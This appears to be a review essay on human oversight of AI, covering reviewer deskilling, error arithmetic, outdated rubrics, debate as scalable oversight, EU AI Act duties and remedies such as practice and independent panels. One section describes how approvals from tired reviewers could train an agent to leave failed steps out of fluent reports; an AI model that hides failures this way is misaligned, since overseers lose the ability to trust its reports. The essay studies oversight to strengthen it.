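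*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight in a similar way. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for one patient is doing real-time oversight. A designer who tracks errors across many patients and retrains the system is doing systemic oversight. The radiologist's correction helps the next patient only if it reaches the designer. The paper warns that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

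Overseers need more than knowledge and power. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts two further conditions from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: overseers must be in control of themselves, which rules out exhaustion, and they must want to do the job properly.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why noticing errors gets harder as machines improve. She wrote mainly about industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. Designers often automated these plants because they thought operators were unreliable, yet they left operators the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, including handling failures.

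When an experienced operator has to bring a tank back to the right temperature, he makes a few adjustments and the temperature settles smoothly. A novice overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots in the other direction. The experienced operator's sense of timing fades without use, so after a year of only watching the computer, he may handle the tank like a novice. He then can't easily tell whether the temperature swings come from a fault in the plant or from his own handling. He also needs more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

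The operator also needs to understand the plant. Bainbridge argued that people build up this knowledge by acting and seeing what happens, and that they recall it more easily if they use it often. Classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. Some people already worried in 1983 that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for it, but an operator who has to respond to an alarm at once doesn't have that time.

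Watching the computer isn't enough, because experiments have shown that even highly motivated people lose effective attention after about half an hour when very little happens on the display. An alarm can monitor the computer instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

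Bainbridge saw a more serious irony in the operator's job. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" because the operator can't repeat the calculations in time and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

The paper reports no new experiment, and some of its argument applies less well to office work. Someone reviewing a legal memo can usually stop and think, whereas a plant operator may have only seconds. But the reviewer still needs knowledge that comes from doing the work, and few people stay alert while checking hundreds of good memos.

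### How weak approvals become training data

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further than Bainbridge and argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the overseer. An agent working on a long task repeatedly asks its user to approve the next step. To answer well, the user has to understand the task and the plan, remember what the agent has done and foresee what the step might break. Most of the steps are harmless, so the user gradually stops reading the requests. The paper cites research in which experienced programmers trusted an agent to follow its plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover the fault.

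The damage can then spread to the next model. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how users respond. If a tired user approves a fluent plan without checking it, and the developer counts the approval as a success, training makes such plans more likely. Even if nobody intends it, the next agent may write more confident summaries that are easier to skim, so users check even less.

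Training on approvals from reviewers who miss many errors doesn't always make a model worse, however. Experts reviewing the output of EduPanel, an AI system that rates teaching videos, caught 44 percent of the errors that researchers had planted and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct output (*EduPanel*, 2026). Reviewers like these would approve 56 percent of wrong answers and 90 percent of correct ones, so training on their approvals would still favor correct answers.

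Suppose reviewers approve 95 percent of an agent's reports that leave out a failed step, because those reports read so well, but only 90 percent of reports that include it. Training would then favor the omission. The loop therefore requires only one kind of error that looks better to reviewers than the truth, even if they judge other things well.

Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and do not measure it. Much of their evidence about tired overseers comes from programmers' own accounts, and the brain study they cite was of people writing essays with AI, not supervising an agent. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by noting that search engine users judge the pages returned, while agent users authorize actions. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. A developer could test for the loop by having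 independent experts recheck a sample of approved work before using the approvals for training.

### When a better system makes up for a weaker reviewer

It may not matter much if reviewers get worse while the system gets better. The number of errors that reach customers is

N × e × (1 − c)

where N is the number of outputs, e is the share that contain an error, and c is the share of errors the reviewer catches. For 1,000 outputs, this gives:

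| Error rate | Errors made | Missed by a reviewer who catches 80% | Missed by a reviewer who catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 1 | 2.5 |

If a system's error rate falls from 2 percent to 0.5 percent while its reviewer goes from catching 80 percent of errors to catching 50 percent, missed errors fall from 4 to 2.5 per 1,000 cases. Customers are better off even though the reviewer has lost skill. The reviewer now misses two and a half times as large a share of the errors, so customers gain whenever the system's error rate falls by more than that factor. This is a strong argument against preserving every reviewing skill no matter what it takes, and it may be decisive for routine work where mistakes do little harm.

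But it assumes that the remaining errors are as easy to catch as the old ones. Developers are likely to fix the errors that reviewers report, so the ones left are those that reviewers don't see. If the weaker reviewer catches only 10% of the five remaining errors, an average of 4.5 get through, more than the original 4. A reviewer who learned the job from the system could easily miss that many, because the system's mistakes would look normal.

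Adding a second reviewer helps only if the two miss different things. Two people who each catch half the errors will together miss a quarter if their misses are unrelated, but half if they miss the same ones. AI reviewers can also consistently miss certain kinds of errors. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked leading models to compare pairs of research proposals that differed by one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws and favored conventional practice even when it was the source of the flaw. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studied when to accept an AI judge's verdict and when to escalate, also found confident errors. It concludes that no automated judge should decide consequential matters alone.

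Rare, severe errors change the result even more. Suppose that a system makes 200 errors in 10,000 outputs. Of these, 199 cost $100 each and one costs $100,000. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of both kinds leaves an expected loss of

0.2 × (199 × $100 + $100,000) = $23,980

The developer then cuts the number of errors to 50, but the severe one is still among them. With a reviewer who catches only half, the expected loss is

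0.5 × (49 × $100 + $100,000) = $52,450

The number of missed errors has fallen from 40 to 25, but the expected loss has more than doubled. A company that tracks only its error rate would think its customers were safer.

False alarms also become a bigger problem as the system improves. At the rates in *EduPanel*, a reviewer of 1,000 outputs with 2 percent errors would make about 9 correct objections and 98 mistaken ones. With 0.5 percent errors, the reviewer would make about 2 correct objections and 100 mistaken ones. A reviewer who is wrong that often may sensibly stop objecting, and would then fail to report severe errors too.

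### When the standard is out of date

These calculations assume that somebody knows which outputs are wrong. In 2021 the US Preventive Services Task Force lowered its recommended starting age for colorectal cancer screening from 50 to 45 for people at average risk. Suppose a clinic's AI assistant learned from older records, and the rubric used to grade it awards points for telling these patients to start at 50. A healthy 47-year-old asks whether to get screened, and the assistant tells her to wait three years. The answer earns full marks and a reviewer using the same rubric approves it, so the measured error rate is zero.

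A doctor who has read the new screening recommendation can notice the assistant's error and show that it is one. But the old screening age may be in the assistant's instructions, in the documents it searches, in its weights and in the rubric used to train it. If the developer corrects only the instructions, the assistant may give the right answer until its next round of training, when the old rubric will penalize that answer. The doctor can tell the patient to get screened today, but only someone with access to the rubric can correct it so that training doesn't reinforce the old screening age again.

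This case is relatively easy because the new standard has a date and a published text. Recognizing that a standard ought to change before anyone has changed it is harder. One reason for the lower age was that colorectal cancer had become more common among younger adults. A clinic that followed the old rule did not routinely screen healthy 47-year-olds, so its screening records would have contained little evidence that the rule was wrong. That evidence had to come from other sources, such as cancer registries and doctors who treated younger patients. Practitioners who only check whether the assistant followed the rule have less reason to look for such evidence.

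Even a published recommendation takes judgment to apply. The task force gave screening at ages 45 to 49 a lower grade than screening at ages 50 to 75, so a rubric that awarded the same points for both would hide the difference in the strength of the advice. In other fields, there may be no single right answer to update. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) studied radiation oncology, where specialists may have five valid ways to treat the same patient and the standards shift as knowledge and technology change.

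### Whether AI can help people judge its work

Some researchers think people can oversee work they couldn't do themselves. Their field, scalable oversight, studies how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. In one method, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Even if the person can't find a flaw in an argument alone, they may recognize it once the opposing system points it out.

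Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using 507 judgments by people without expertise in the subjects. The questions covered unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, and each offered one true and one false statement. Participants chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The share of correct choices rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent.

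Other participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, sometimes the false one. They did no better afterward (48.8 percent) than before (51.3 percent). Most people who use AI at work also consult a single assistant, with nobody arguing the other side.

The gain from debate is encouraging, but people still chose the wrong statement more than 40 percent of the time, when guessing would have been right half the time. They also didn't clearly learn the subject. Their accuracy on a related point rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent after the debate, but the increase was not statistically significant. The researchers could score the answers only because they already knew which statements were true.

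Debate worked less reliably when weaker AI models judged it. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0, a drop that could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives a more optimistic view of using debate to produce training rewards, but it also cites a 2025 study of four kinds of oversight games. Debate did best of the four when they were compared at the same gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system, but success fell in all four as the overseen system grew stronger.

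A more cooperative method may be easier for the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes breaking a complex disagreement into simpler points that a weaker judge can check. For example, two AI systems might disagree about whether a homeowner qualifies for a tax break because they have different dates for when she moved out. She can check the date without knowing tax law.

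These methods could reduce the skill needed to notice errors, and sometimes help prove that an error exists. They are less useful for catching an outdated standard, because two copies of a model that both learned the old screening age may never mention the new one. They also don't give the judge access to the model or the authority to change it.

### What European law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, education and medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider, usually the developer, must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Laux and Ruschemeier,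 in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this bias between providers and deployers, the organizations that use the systems.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

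These powers over a system's operation are useful, but neither article gives the overseer a right to change the model or its rubric. The clinic's doctor could overrule the advice to the 47-year-old, and the clinic might have to stop using the assistant, but the provider would still decide how to fix it. Neither article specifies how to measure competence or whether an overseer must be able to do the work without AI. A person who can no longer recognize the system's errors arguably lacks the "necessary competence," but a regulator or court would have to agree.

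These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives start dates of December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses that the Act lists in an annex, such as hiring, and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards for complying with them were late.

The Act also originally required providers and deployers of any AI system to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on July 8, now requires them only to take measures to support AI literacy, and they need not guarantee a specific level for any individual. Lawmakers wanted to reduce the burden, particularly on smaller firms. The stricter competence rule for people who oversee high-risk systems remains.

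### Practice, rotation and independent panels

The simplest remedy is to keep doing some of the work without AI. Bainbridge suggested giving operators hands-on control for a short period in each shift, or simulator practice if that wasn't feasible. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice on the job.

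Ehsan and colleagues saw some professionals try to keep their skills sharp on their own initiative. For a year, they followed 42 people at a North American hospital system that had introduced AI software for planning radiation treatment. Planning became 15 percent faster, but by the ninth month at least three dosimetrists, the specialists who design the plans, said they had become slower without the software. One clinician made at least one plan a week without AI. Another ran a weekly contest in which colleagues guessed the software's output before seeing it. They believed this helped, but the researchers did not measure whether it did.

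When a physicist called for protected practice time, a hospital administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." Practice may take less time than that reply suggests. If a plan takes 100 minutes by hand and 85 with AI, making one plan in 20 by hand adds 15 minutes to 1,700 minutes of work, or less than 1 percent. Someone who has already become slower at planning by hand would take longer, which is a reason to start practicing early.

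The guessing contest resembles what Mitchell and colleagues call pre-commitment, in which reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's. This gives them practice and makes them less likely to drift toward the AI's answer. But doing it for every case would use up much of the time the AI saves. Bainbridge cited a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too. Using pre-commitment on a random sample of cases, plus any with severe consequences, seems more practical.

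Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks and rotation between assisted and unassisted work, but they do not test them. Short rotations may not be enough, since the Polish endoscopists' unassisted detection fell even though they worked without AI on some days. A hospital could compare alternating days with alternating blocks of several weeks.

Asking people to check everything is unlikely to work. Faas and colleagues gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to review 82 AI-graded test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases, or to learn where the AI was weak and look for points it had wrongly awarded. Such targeted checking takes more knowledge of both the subject and the system, but it keeps the reviewer's work worthwhile.

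Employers also need to know whether their reviewers still catch errors. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, 1,000 outputs contain only five errors, too few to distinguish a good reviewer from a mediocre one. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, much as the foreman in Taylor's ball factory mixed defective balls into test lots. Bainbridge warned against adding artificial failures to a computer, because operators would stop trusting it. A company could reduce this risk by planting few errors, telling reviewers about them in advance and removing any they miss before the work reaches a customer. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. Reviewers would therefore also need a promise that poor results lead to rest or training rather than dismissal.

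None of this lets a reviewer change an outdated rubric. To make that possible, a developer could set up an independent panel of practitioners who still do some of the work without the system and whose pay doesn't depend on approving it. The evidence for panels is indirect. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the accuracy of weighted group votes rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent after a debate, the best result for human judges. But the judges were not experts, and they were choosing between two statements rather than writing a medical standard. When panels of similar judges discussed their answers, members of a correct minority gave up their position more often than members of a mistaken minority switched to the correct one. The opposite happened in diverse panels.

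Members of a panel should therefore have different training and record their views before they talk. They would also need to see the rubric and a sample of the system's output. The developer could keep the final decision but agree to answer the panel's objections by a fixed date and publish its reasons. In the screening case, the panel could ask the developer to put the new age in both the rubric and the assistant's instructions, then check the assistant's answers again after the next round of training.
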